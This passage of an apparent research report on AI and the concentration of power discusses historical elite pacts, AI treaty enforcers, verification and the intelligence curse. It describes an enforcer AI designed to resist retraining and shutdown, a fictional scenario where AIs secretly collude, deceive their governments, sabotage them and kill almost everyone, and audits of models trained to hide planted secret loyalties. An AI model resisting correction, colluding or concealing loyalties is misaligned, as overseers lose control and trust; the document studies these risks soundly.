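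Burton and Higley's theory fits the origins of the pacts in England, Colombia and Genoa, but the first two are weak tests because they were among the cases used to develop it. Genoa is a fairer test. Its clans had fought for 30 years without a lasting victory, and the emperor's demands created the crisis. But the clans never stopped preparing for war. Venice's nobles and Chile's commanders made their pacts without first fighting an inconclusive conflict with each other, and Venice's pact lasted longest of all. The theory also can't explain why England's pact let more people in and Colombia's National Front didn't. It risks circular reasoning too, since people may call a conflict inconclusive only because they know a settlement followed.

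The doorstep conditions predict which pacts lasted better than they predict which pacts let more people in. Venice and England met all three and have the longest records, while Genoa's clans kept their own armies and eventually used them. But England let more people in and Venice did not, so the conditions can't explain that difference. North, Wallis and Weingast could reply that they never claimed the conditions were sufficient. Chile let outsiders in without fully meeting the conditions, but it had been a democracy until 1973 and was returning to rules its citizens remembered.

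### What kept the durable pacts together

Caesar and Octavian had legions that would follow them against their partners, and Stalin controlled appointments. The longer-lasting pacts made both advantages harder to acquire.

The Venetian state owned the war galleys and rented them out for trade, and England's army depended on Parliament for its pay. Chile's navy and air force had always been independent of the army, so Pinochet could promote his supporters in one service but not in all. Barros concludes that a non-democratic government can be bound by its own rules only if power inside it is divided this way. Genoa's clans were the exception, and they needed a podestà to keep them from fighting each other.

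The pacts also kept the strongest partner from controlling important appointments. From 1268 Venice chose its doge through alternating rounds of nominations and lotteries, which made the result hard to rig. Colombia divided appointments by a fixed quota. In most of these pacts a seat belonged to an organisation or an office, so removing one person did not remove the veto. Pinochet still had to deal with the air force after he removed Leigh, whereas Octavian took over Lepidus's army and provinces when he removed him.

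All five pacts are included here because they lasted long enough for historians to study them. Other groups may have adopted similar rules and collapsed within a year, so the rules may look more effective than they are. Equal strength could also explain both the rules and the peace, since evenly matched partners are more likely to insist on quotas and vetoes.

The members of Kokotajlo and colleagues' fictional committee also control their AIs jointly. But the company heads among them have merged their firms, so if the others expelled one of these executives, there would be no independent organisation to send a replacement. A legislature or a surviving rival company could send one, as the Chilean air force did.

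### Why a durable pact can stay closed

Trade made newcomers rich in both Venice and Genoa. Genoa let all its residents trade overseas, and Greif says this helped undermine the podestà, because families outside the clans could afford to arm themselves. Venice brought the most dangerous newcomers into the nobility and shut the rest out of the most profitable trade. Its pact outlasted Genoa's by more than 450 years. Genoa's feuding clans were probably a bigger problem than its open markets, but excluding outsiders may well have helped Venice's nobles stay united, since they all had the same privileges to protect.

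Colombia's parties excluded outsiders for a similar reason. An equal division of seats between two parties would have made no sense if a third could have won some. In Chile, letting outsiders in ended the junta's rule, so its members had to accept losing office. Pinochet softened the loss by remaining commander of the army until 1998.

Of these five pacts, only England's both lasted and let more people in, and 143 years passed between the Bill of Rights and the Reform Act of 1832. Venice's nobles were still excluding almost everyone else when their republic fell. People who expect a stable oligarchy over AI to become more democratic therefore need some reason besides its stability.

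## Could AI systems enforce a deal among their owners?

In the pacts that lasted, the members mostly had to restrain one another. Genoa's podestà was an outsider, but he was weaker than either clan and could only tip the balance between them. Partners who controlled advanced AI might be able to build an enforcer that was impartial and stronger than any one of them, which no earlier rulers had.

Suppose three partners agree that none of them will send drones into another's territory unless the third consents. To enforce this rule, an AI would have to keep the terms fixed, so that no partner could quietly reword them. It would have to detect breaches, which means knowing what all three were doing with their drones and data centres, including any they had hidden. It would also have to refuse a forbidden order, even from the partner who owned the building it ran in. That partner would then want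 to retrain it or switch it off, so the AI would have to resist both.

An AI that resists replacement would also resist correction. Dickens saw the same problem with giving a superintelligence a permanent commitment to democracy. The partners could allow changes by unanimous consent, but any partner who benefited from a mistake in the terms could then veto the correction.

Fixed terms also need interpreting. A partner might describe a flight across the border as a training exercise, and somebody would have to decide whether it counted as a breach. Finnveden and colleagues think a central interpreter would help because everyone could follow its rulings, whereas separate AIs might develop slightly different values and come into conflict. A single interpreter could fail, so they suggest several that settle their disagreements before anyone acts on a ruling. They would also have copies that knew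 less about a case check the copies that knew more, in case the extra information had changed their values. But a summary that leaves something out can easily make a good decision look terrible, so the checkers would need a very high standard of proof.

### Consensus-1

Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine such an enforcer in the slowdown ending of their scenario. In July 2028, the strongest American and Chinese AIs negotiate a treaty between their countries. They don't trust each other at all, so they agree to design a third AI, called Consensus-1. Its main duty is to enforce the treaty, despite any later orders or attempts to retrain it. The two AIs also design chips that can run only Consensus-1, and both countries start replacing their old chips with these under international monitoring.

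Kokotajlo and colleagues say that nobody could build such an AI today. They think building one will be easy once people know how to make a superintelligence reliably follow a specification, because the same methods would make it follow a treaty. They expect the replacement to be harder, since each country has to be sure that the other is really carrying it out.

The countries don't have to find and replace every chip. Suppose each has AI-run forces with a strength of 100, and Consensus-1 controls 30% of each country's forces when one country breaks the treaty. That country can then use only 70 against 130, which is the 30 it has lost plus all 100 on the other side.

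The same arithmetic works for unequal countries. In the scenario, the leading American company has about five times as much computing power as its Chinese rival in late 2027. If strength were proportional to computing power, America would have a strength of 500 and China 100. After converting 40% of its forces, America would have 300 that still obeyed it, and the converted 200 plus China's 100 would match them. In general, a country with strength *S* facing a country with strength *s* loses its advantage once it has converted a fraction (*S* − *s*)/2*S* of its forces. This fraction is always less than half, so converting most of the chips would be enough however unequal the countries were.

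For a truce with many members, the main benefit might be automatic enforcement. Suppose five partners start with 20 each and all have converted half to Consensus-1. A partner who breaks the truce has 10 left, while Consensus-1 has 50 even if the other four do nothing. Nobody has to risk his life by being the first to object, or wait for someone else to.

But these calculations measure power only in chips. A converted data centre is useful to the enforcer only if it controls weapons, factories or power supplies, and a government could send loyal human troops to cut off the data centre's electricity. The early months would also be risky, because a country that was about to lose its chance of winning might attack first, as General B did. In the scenario, the two countries upgrade their data centres gradually and on similar schedules, so that neither gains by backing out. They can also replace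 the most important chips first. A country could still hide a few data centres, but once most of its infrastructure ran on the new chips, Consensus-1 would hunt for the hidden ones.

### Whose deal the AI would enforce

The treaty in the scenario hides a private agreement between the American and Chinese AIs. Before the governments sign anything, the Chinese AI secretly tells the American one that it doesn't care about China and would betray the country. It wants power, computing resources and certain kinds of information. The two AIs agree that the American AI will get most of the resources in space and the Chinese AI the rest. They then write a public treaty that gives both governments almost everything they want, and design Consensus-1 to enforce the private agreement too.

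The American AI reports all this to the White House, but the Chinese AI tells its government only about the public treaty. Around 2030, China's AI systems sabotage the government's attempts to suppress protests, and a bloodless coup ends Communist Party rule.

In the other ending of the scenario, neither government understands the deal it has signed. Both AIs have goals that their makers never intended, and they would rather compromise than fight each other. They design Consensus-1, which shares their goals, although the governments believe it wants both countries to flourish. In 2030 it kills almost everyone.

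Although these stories are invented, they show a weakness in the plan. Chinese inspectors could confirm that every American chip was running Consensus-1 and still not know what Consensus-1 would do. They would have to trust whoever designed it. An AI designer could also undermine the deal without having hidden goals of its own. If one partner had secretly made it loyal to him, it could build an enforcer that served him, and the others would help install it.

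In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose a less drastic arrangement. Each state would keep its own AI agents, which would obey it unless an order breached a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would reason about whether the action was legal under the treaty. Nobody would have to create an AI stronger than every party. But each state would have to believe that the others had built their agents this way, and agents working for different states might read the same clause differently. *Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies a technical gap in the proposal, which assumes that an AI can reflect on legal questions and then decide to refuse. An AI might instead write a careful legal analysis and carry out the order anyway.

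### How the partners could check on each other

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. It treats the response to a violation as a separate part of an agreement. According to the paper, verification would probably be much easier if an agreement covered only the most capable AI systems.

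Kokotajlo and colleagues list four options for an agreement between the United States and China:

- Intelligence agencies could use spies, satellites and hacking to look for large training runs. This is the easiest option to defeat, because a country could train a model on a hidden and closely guarded server.
- Both countries could switch off their AI chips and let inspectors confirm it. This is simple and therefore the most reliable option, but it would be extremely expensive. Each country would also assume that the other had kept some chips running in secret. A hidden cluster with 5% of a country's former computing power could do research at only about 5% of the former speed, but over time the side that was better at hiding would pull ahead.
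- The chips could report what they were doing. Each country would register its best chips with the other, and a device sealed in a secure box with each chip would check that it was complying. Someone might tamper with the devices, so both countries would have to help design them, supervise their installation and allow regular inspections.
- AI might make reliable lie detectors possible, and each government could then question the other's officials. Today's detectors don't work very well, and politicians don't want better ones because they would find it harder to lie.

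Monitoring the chips seems the most promising way to maintain a long truce. Hidden data centres would matter less than in a shutdown, because the large monitored ones would keep running and small hidden ones couldn't compete with them. Spying would be an even weaker safeguard for partners within one country, since the intelligence agency would probably answer to one of them.

In the scenario, both countries have worked on these methods by late 2027. Their engineers think the methods could work, but neither government is convinced that they would expose a cheat, so the two countries sign nothing. They agree to a deal the following summer, partly because their AIs, one of which is deceiving its own government, argue persuasively that verification will be reliable.

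### One AI with several owners

Partners who shared an AI would also have to decide how much weight it should give to each partner's interests. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that permanently equal weights, the obvious choice for an equal truce, can be a worse deal for every partner, as each judges it when signing.

Critch and Russell look for policies that are Pareto-optimal, which means that no other policy would make one owner better off without making another worse off. Each owner judges this by his own beliefs about what is likely to happen. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, if the owners share the same beliefs, an AI can follow such a policy by maximising a fixed, weighted sum of their interests. Critch and Russell prove that this no longer holds when the owners' beliefs differ. The AI then has to judge what is good for each owner by that owner's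 own beliefs, and shift weight towards the owners whose beliefs best predicted what it has observed.

Let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be the weights of two owners at the start, and let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities they gave to an event that then happens. The first owner's new weight is

*w*₁*p*₁ / (*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂).

Suppose the two owners begin with equal weights of 0.5, and the first thinks the event is 80% likely while the second thinks it is 20% likely. If it happens, the first owner's weight is multiplied by 0.8 to give 0.4, and the second's by 0.2 to give 0.1. Scaled to add up to one, the weights become 0.8 and 0.2. If the first owner then wins a second bet at the same odds, they become about 0.94 and 0.06. If the first event doesn't happen, the weights after that bet are instead 0.2 for the first owner and 0.8 for the second.

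Critch and Russell use an example to explain why both owners would agree to this. Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 27. If each were only 80% sure, each would expect 24, still more than from an equal split.

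Both are happy with the plan until they see the cake, and then one of them gets all of it. The same could happen to two company heads who jointly own an AI. Suppose one thinks a new type of chip has an 80% chance of working and the other thinks it has a 20% chance. The chip works, and the AI now gives the first owner four times as much weight as the second. If they valued control as Alice and Bob value cake, the AI would give the first owner all the control, turning their truce into a dictatorship even though neither had cheated.

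The loser would then want to get out of the deal. Critch and Russell acknowledge this problem, saying that such contracts could make negotiations more successful if the parties are still willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. An enforcer like Consensus-1 could force the loser to comply, but it would be protecting one-person rule.

The proof also assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from their disagreements. An owner who had secretly built a better forecasting model would break this assumption and could expect to win more of the bets.

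Partners who wanted to stay equal could fix the weights, though in the cake example with beliefs of 80% and 20%, each would give up an expected gain of 4. They could also let the AI settle bets with income but never with control of the armed forces or votes on the model specification. Or they could pool their information first, since partners who end up with the same beliefs lose nothing by fixing the weights. Small disagreements may not matter. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure, the robot would still cut the cake in half, because it does so unless one person's weight exceeds two-thirds.

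But fixed weights might make partners less willing to share an AI at all. Critch and Russell point out that countries that can't agree on a policy for a joint system may each build their own, and then race to make it more powerful. Fixed weights rule out bets on control, which makes a truce safer once it has begun but less attractive to an owner who is confident in his own predictions. The mathematics doesn't show which risk is greater, because it doesn't cover what owners might do to the AI, or to each other, once the AI is running.

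### Whether auditors can tell what an AI is loyal to

All of these designs work only if the partners can check that an AI serves the people it should. Researchers have begun to measure how well auditors can do this by planting hidden behaviours in AI models for the auditors to find.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country. They trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. At least one guess was right in about 36% of the investigations. This rose to 58% when another AI wrote many varied prompts for the investigator, the largest improvement from any extra tool. Tools that read a model's internal workings helped with some models but did less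 well overall.

Those rates are too low for partners whose survival depends on the answer. Repeating the audit may not solve this, because audits of the same model often fail for the same reason. Three audits would find the hidden behaviour 93% of the time if each had an independent 58% chance of success, but the investigator's success varied with the behaviour. Without extra tools, it found a planted behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts and a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. Repetition would probably help more with different auditors using different methods than with one auditor.

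The success rate also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the behaviour into the model, so it could be much higher or lower for a real plot. Their investigator was a fairly small AI model. A stronger one might do better, but a stronger target might also be better at hiding. Finnveden and colleagues assume that the testers will typically be at least as capable as the AI they are testing, so they can recognise harmful actions and design tests that the AI can't tell from reality. A partner who had fallen behind would have to test a stronger AI with a weaker one. Even capable testers can't simulate every situation in advance, so Finnveden and colleagues would also supervise the AI in unfamiliar situations and use tools to read its reasoning.

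Auditors can examine how a model was trained if its makers allow it. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a loyalty to a politician in small open models and found that testing the finished models mostly missed it, while checking the training data caught it. Partners in a truce would therefore want to see one another's training data, which companies normally guard closely, and to be sure that nobody had removed anything from it.

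An AI enforcer also has to stay within the authority its owners have given it, and it could exceed that authority without being loyal to anyone else. It could, for example, attack a partner who had done nothing wrong. OpenAI took a week to recognise that its own agents were involved in the Hugging Face break-in, and a partner trying to monitor a rival's agents would know much less about them. Even a week might be too long if the balance of power was changing quickly.

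### What would settle the question

The best evidence would be an audit that each rival could run and whose results all of them accepted, even the one the results hurt. A summit in Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario illustrates how hard this could be. American diplomats warn their Chinese counterparts that China's AI is probably disloyal, and offer to prove it if they can examine the model's weights. The Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. The Americans then propose tests that China can run in its own data centres. China has its older AIs build and run the tests, and the model passes. The Americans reply that the model may have sabotaged them, since it has been in charge of security at those data centres, and the talks make no progress.

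Partners might do better with an enforcer they designed together. China refused to hand over the weights because the model was its own, but a jointly designed enforcer's weights and training data could belong to all the partners from the start. Each partner could then examine a copy on computers he trusted, using an auditing AI that the others had not helped build.

The partners could test their auditors before relying on them. Each partner would plant hidden loyalties in some models, leave others clean, and have the other partners try to identify which were which. Including clean models would let them measure how often auditors make false accusations, which could end a truce. Sheshadri and colleagues planted something in all 56 of their models, so their success rates don't show how often an auditor would accuse a clean one. Suppose the partners audited 100 models, one of them disloyal, using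 an audit that caught 58% of disloyal models and accused 5% of loyal ones. They could expect about five false accusations and would have a 42% chance of missing the disloyal model.

If auditors working for different rivals kept reaching the same correct verdicts in such trials, even about models more capable than their own tools, AI enforcement would look much more feasible. The partners would also need to see a shared AI refuse an order from its most powerful owner, and see that owner fail to replace it. If each side's auditors kept passing their own side's models and failing everyone else's, the partners could rely on nothing better than their own ability to fight back.

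## What makes rulers share power, and whether AI removes it

People outside ruling groups have relied on their ability to fight back, which they had because rulers needed their work and obedience. A rough balance among the people at the top has also helped keep power dispersed, because it stops any one of them from ruling alone.

Rulers' dependence on workers and the balance of power among rivals can each disappear while the other remains. Three company heads with equally good AI and no need for workers could keep one another in check and ignore everyone else. A president with no rivals would still have to keep millions of people willing to work if his economy ran on human labour. Dependence therefore matters most for whether the public has any power, and balance matters most for whether one person or several rule.

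### Concessions that people could believe

Britain's rulers extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, although they could expect poorer voters to raise their taxes. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the rulers did so because they feared revolution. They could have offered money instead, but nobody would have believed a promise to keep paying after the unrest died down (the commitment problem). Extending the vote was a more believable commitment because it changed who would set taxes in later years.

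Their model shows when redistributing money would have been enough to prevent a revolution. Suppose 80% of people are poor and earn 50 a year, while the other 20% earn 300, so the average is 100. The state can tax incomes at up to 40%, because above that people move their wealth out of its reach. If it taxes everyone at that rate and shares the proceeds equally, a poor person pays 20, gets back 40 and ends up with 70. A revolution would destroy half the economy but give the poor all the rest, or 62.5 each.

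The poor would rather have permanent redistribution than a revolution, and would rather have a revolution than stay at 50. Now suppose the rich keep the vote to themselves and pay only in years when the poor are able to revolt. If the chance of such a year is *q*, and people value next year's income at 90% of this year's, the offer is worth the same to a poor person as a steady income of

0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × [70*q* + 50(1 − *q*)] = 52 + 18*q*.

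This exceeds 62.5 only if *q* is above about 58%. If the poor can revolt in just one year in five, the offer is worth 55.6, and only the vote will prevent a revolution. The rich therefore extend the vote when the threat of revolt is rare. If the threat is frequent, money is enough, because everyone knows the rich will soon have to pay again. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, got a welfare state rather than a wider franchise.

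The British figures are consistent with their argument. The Gini coefficient measures income inequality from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has all of it). In England and Wales it rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, then fell to 0.443 by 1901. Taxes grew from about 8% of national product in 1867 to almost 19% in 1927, though the First World War must account for part of that. Events abroad fit too. According to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands followed the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany.

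Elites may also have extended the vote because their values changed, because their factions were competing for new supporters, or because the middle class pushed for reform to gain power for itself. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all three probably helped, especially in winning women the vote, but consider the threat of revolution the main reason poorer people got it in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. The University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* objects that states lacked the machinery for redistributive taxes before they extended the vote. Elites may even have avoided building it. If states did lack it, the rich could not have made large payments instead of extending the vote.

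AI could remove the threat of revolution on which this account depends. In the example, if AI-run police could make a revolution destroy 60% of the economy instead of half, each poor person would get only 50 from it and have no reason to revolt. AI could also undermine the model's assumption that nobody can take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson defend this assumption by saying that it is hard to exclude people once they have formed parties. A ruler who could easily suppress those parties could break a promise of votes as readily as a promise of money.

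### Supporters, information and officials

Revolutions are rare, and some rulers provide schools and clean water without facing one. Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors presented in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), attributes this to the size of the ruling coalition. The selectorate is everyone who could have a say in choosing the ruler.

A ruler with $1 million could keep his supporters loyal by dividing it among them as cash or by providing clean water, worth $100 to every citizen. With 100 supporters, he would pay cash, because each would get $10,000. With 100,000, each would get only $10, so he would provide water. He would switch at 10,000 supporters, when each cash share is worth $100. People outside the coalition get clean water only because the ruler can't afford to give everyone inside it a bribe worth more than the water.

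Supporters in a small coalition also have more to fear from a change of ruler. If a new ruler picked 100 supporters at random from a selectorate of 10,000, each old supporter would have only a 1% chance of keeping his place. A ruler can therefore keep some of the money for himself without losing his supporters' loyalty.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that governments with larger coalitions provided more public goods in many countries. But large coalitions mostly exist in democracies, so their measure may partly have picked up other features of democracy. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008) that most of the results disappeared once the analysis controlled for democracy. The original team ran new tests and defended the theory. The incentive in the example is plausible either way, but the data don't show how much of good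 government it explains.

If loyal AI replaced most of a ruler's soldiers and officials, he might need only 100 supporters instead of 100,000. His citizens would then lose their water, even though he was no poorer or crueller than before.

In *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020), David Stasavage argues that long before modern elections, rulers governed with councils or assemblies when they were weak. A ruler who didn't know how much his subjects produced, and had no officials to find out or collect taxes, needed people who could tell him and persuade others to pay. Subjects had even more bargaining power if they could move away. Medieval European kings were weak in this way, whereas Chinese emperors had a trained bureaucracy and could raise far more tax without consulting an assembly.

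AI could give any government the information and the officials that those kings lacked. It could estimate each household's income from payment records and handle every tax return. But Stasavage's history also shows that the order matters. England had a strong parliament before it had a strong bureaucracy, and the parliament survived. Existing democracies might likewise keep their assemblies if they introduce AI officials under the assemblies' control. Even then, governments would no longer rely solely on assemblies for the information they need.

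### Oil income

Pumping oil takes few workers, so countries that depend on it offer a modern test of what happens when a government can pay its bills without relying on most of its people. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil and minerals tended to be less democratic. Ross suggested that this income let their governments keep taxes low, hand out favours and pay for strong security forces.

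Other researchers dispute the size of this effect, or whether it exists. Countries with oil may differ from others in ways that would have made them undemocratic anyway. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore compared countries with their own pasts, in some cases back to the 19th century, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as their resource income grew. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over oil income that foreign companies had kept.

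If Andersen and Ross are right, a valuable resource weakens democracy only when the government receives the income. AI income now goes mainly to private companies, but a government that taxed or took over those companies would be in the same position as the oil states after the 1970s.

Oil doesn't determine how rulers treat their people either. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and autocrats had ruled both since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the wealth, they fell from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared the two countries, think that oil-rich rulers prefer to enrich themselves but pay for welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. This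 agrees with Acemoglu and Robinson's view that rulers make concessions to people they fear.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect AI income to work like oil income. In their online essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, they argue that governments and companies invest in ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in taxes and profits, and they can threaten a government's hold on power through votes or revolt. Governments build schools because educated workers pay more tax, and technology companies offer free meals because skilled engineers can leave. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, nobody would earn a return from educating or hiring people.

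Some people reply that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine accept this but ask who would pay the teachers. Governments would no longer need an educated workforce, and parents without jobs would have no money for fees.

They expect the intelligence curse to be worse than the resource curse. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and guard its palaces, and it has reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AI could replace the officials and guards as well, and it would not run out. Carvalho expects elites in this position to undo reforms such as public education, and to have no reason to support a basic income for people who have lost their jobs.

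The comparison with oil states has weaknesses. Oil stays valuable in the ground, whereas an AI model loses much of its value when a competitor releases a better one, so owners may have to spend their profits on keeping up. An oil state also sells to foreigners who have money, whereas companies would lose most of their customers if most people had no income. Drago and Laine answer that the owners could trade energy, land, computers and robots with one another, and that an economy could grow by serving their projects alone, such as colonising Mars. That could happen by the end of the process, but in the early years companies selling AI would still need customers with jobs, and governments would still need those people's taxes.

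Culture and institutions can also resist incentives for a long time. Drago and Laine agree, but think competition between states gradually weakens them. They cite *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), in which MacInnes and colleagues explain how metals changed ancient societies. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite had bronze weapons and chariots, and it dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and power and wealth spread more widely. Carvalho gives a later example from Japan, where skilled samurai swordsmen were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles.

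We can't tell from these examples whether AI will be more like bronze or iron. The best systems need huge data centres, which makes them more like bronze. If models that anyone could run became nearly as good, AI would be more like iron, although people with ordinary computers would still own far fewer machines and robots than the richest companies.

Drago and Laine also discuss three hopes for escaping the curse:

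- AI might make everything so cheap that even neglected people lived well. They think this would help but would leave those people dependent on the goodwill of others.
- One government or company might take control and end the competition. They consider this unlikely and dangerous, since nobody could correct a corrupt ruler.
- AI might help humanity make decisions together, so that competition no longer drove events. They would welcome this but expect AI to replace workers first.

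### The narrow corridor

Drago and Laine worry most about states that become too strong, but states can also be too weak. In their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor*, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that liberty survives only where the state and society are both strong and neither overwhelms the other. A state much stronger than society becomes a "despotic Leviathan" that crushes its people, while a state that is too weak becomes an "absent Leviathan" that can't keep order or protect anyone's rights.

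*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a chart of state power against the power of civil society, each scored from 0 to 10. The corridor runs along the diagonal, where the two scores are close, and widens towards the top because liberty is easier to sustain when both are strong. A country whose scores both rose from 5 to 9 would have more room for error. If only the state's score rose to 9, the country would move towards despotism.

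Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025, *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*) use this framework to ask what AGI would do to free countries. They call free institutions "meta-stable", meaning they can last a long time but a large enough shock can upset them. Technology has produced such shocks before. The paper cites the argument that factory work helped democracy by bringing workers together, which made mass protests more likely and harder to suppress. Automation would remove that advantage.

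Bullock and colleagues describe several ways in which AI could make the state too strong. A government can only control what it can observe, and AI could monitor every camera and payment at once. It could also enforce every rule. In 2022 an American regulator made Tesla recall self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs, as human drivers often do when a junction is empty. Police officers usually overlook this, but software leaves a record of every violation. Officials could also lose their discretion in more serious matters if AI agents, which the paper calls "artificial bureaucrats", did work that now requires human judgment. Control could then pass to whoever directed those agents.

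AI could also leave the state too weak. People might use it to hide money, invent identities or organise uprisings, and billions of AI agents acting for private users might do more than any government could monitor. This complicates the proposals for distributing access to AI, because giving everyone the strongest systems might replace a despotic state with one that couldn't protect people from each other.

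But the same technology could help society keep up with a stronger state. Bullock and colleagues suggest that AI could help legislatures keep their expertise when staff leave, and make government agencies carry out lawmakers' instructions more faithfully. Citizens could have personal agents that negotiate for them, or "digital twins" that predict their views on policies they have no time to study. Encryption and similar tools could protect privacy.

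A better-informed public still needs some way to make the government listen. A minister could learn exactly what a voter wants from the voter's digital twin, but he would not have to care unless the voter could remove him. Whoever ran the twins might also misrepresent the voters or control which proposals the twins considered. These tools are most useful where people already have legal power but lack the time or knowledge to use it.

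### Whether people can act while they still have leverage

Voting is the public's best response to the intelligence curse, because people who lose their jobs can still vote. Today's voters could tax AI companies, buy shares in them for everyone, or limit what the government may do with AI. In *All Watched Over*, published on Windows on Theory, an AI safety researcher accepts that concentrated power may be the default outcome but argues that it is not inevitable, because people and legislators can choose how to trade efficiency against freedom.

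The researcher compares today's AI to the mainframe computers of the 1960s, which were so expensive that only large organisations owned them. Hobbyists imagined small, cheap machines, and their movement led to the personal computer. But the researcher notes that the best AI has so far come from ever larger data centres. Hobbyists are therefore unlikely to spread power this time without help from legislators.

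Norway is an encouraging example, because it had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades when it discovered oil. Its oil fund now holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each citizen. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. However, Norway's government still needed human soldiers, officials and taxpayers while its oil income grew. AI might remove those checks while producing the new income.

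Acemoglu and Robinson's model suggests that if people will soon lose their leverage, they should use it to demand lasting control over later decisions, because a payment or a new benefit may disappear once they are no longer needed. A share of the votes in an AI company, or a legislature's right to refuse military AI, would be more useful than one year's bonus. But workers who had lost their leverage could not defend that control by striking or rebelling, as earlier voters could. Others with power would have to defend it, such as human soldiers, AI systems that obeyed the law, or a rival member of the elite.

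Competition among the elite has sometimes helped outsiders. According to one theory, for example, parties extended the vote to win new supporters. Competition helps outsiders much less if they have nothing to offer. Evenly matched rulers would have reason to court the public as long as elections decided who governed, but if that depended on control of drones and data centres, the rulers could settle their disputes among themselves.

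### How far ahead one developer could get

The balance of power depends partly on how quickly competitors catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024), by the research institute Epoch AI, found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had taken between 5 and 22 months to match the best closed models on several tests. In October 2025, Epoch AI used a broader index and estimated an average lag of about three months.

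The two estimates used different methods, so comparing them doesn't show how much the gap narrowed, and neither covers the models of 2026. Such estimates also leave out models that companies use only internally, so the real leads may be longer. But if the published estimates were roughly right, advantages in AI lasted months rather than decades.

A short lead could still be decisive if AI began to improve itself. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, asks whether the world will end up with one dominant AI or several of similar power. He notes that OpenAI once seemed years ahead, while many laboratories now seem about equal. He argues that the leader would get far ahead only if its AI could double its abilities in much less time than competitors needed to catch up.

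A company that is 12 weeks ahead of a competitor on the same path is twice as capable if capabilities double every 12 weeks. If they double every two weeks, it is 64 times as capable, though its lead is still 12 weeks. If each improvement is harder than the last, growth slows and the competitor gradually closes the gap in capability.

Millidge thinks the slower case somewhat more likely. Training a new model often takes three to six months, so a company in a close race could train only one or two before others caught up. Chips and power plants also take months or years to build. He reads the limited evidence as showing that each gain in ability takes much more effort than the last. But he admits that people may be too quick to assume future AI will improve the way today's does. An AI that learned continuously, or improved the software around it without retraining, could improve faster.

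The leader would then have to turn better AI into control before its rivals caught up. Millidge thinks winning elections or cornering markets would probably take too long. A cyberattack on competing laboratories would be quicker. It could delete their models, or add small errors that slowed their research without anyone knowing why. He thinks defenders usually have the advantage in such attacks, but suspects that a superintelligence would be very good at them.

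Even without an attack, the leader might use its larger resources to grow faster until nobody could resist it. Large human organisations become hard to manage, partly because their members pursue their own interests. AI systems could share information much faster and might not have that problem. Millidge therefore puts more weight on coalitions. A leader that could beat any one rival might still lose to several together, so the others have reason to unite against it early. He compares this to strategy games, in which human players gang up on whoever is winning.

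Real rivals may not see the danger as clearly as players in a game who share a map, because a company could hide its progress. Millidge calls his essay highly speculative and confident predictions foolhardy. He makes a plausible case that several powers could coexist, but the powers he discusses are AIs, and a balance among them may not leave people in charge. AIs that used resources to help humans might lose out to AIs that put everything into growth.

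He also points out that people who fear a single dominant AI have a reason to race, because a close competitor leaves the leader less time to take control. But racing could make companies careless about safety. The *AI 2040* plan is meant to keep competitors close by having them publish their methods and slow down instead.

### Signs that either support was failing

Government revenue is the easiest measure of how much governments depend on their people's work. Drago and Laine propose comparing ordinary countries with resource states. In 2022, taxes on companies provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies rose towards those levels while income taxes shrank, governments would depend less on their people's work.

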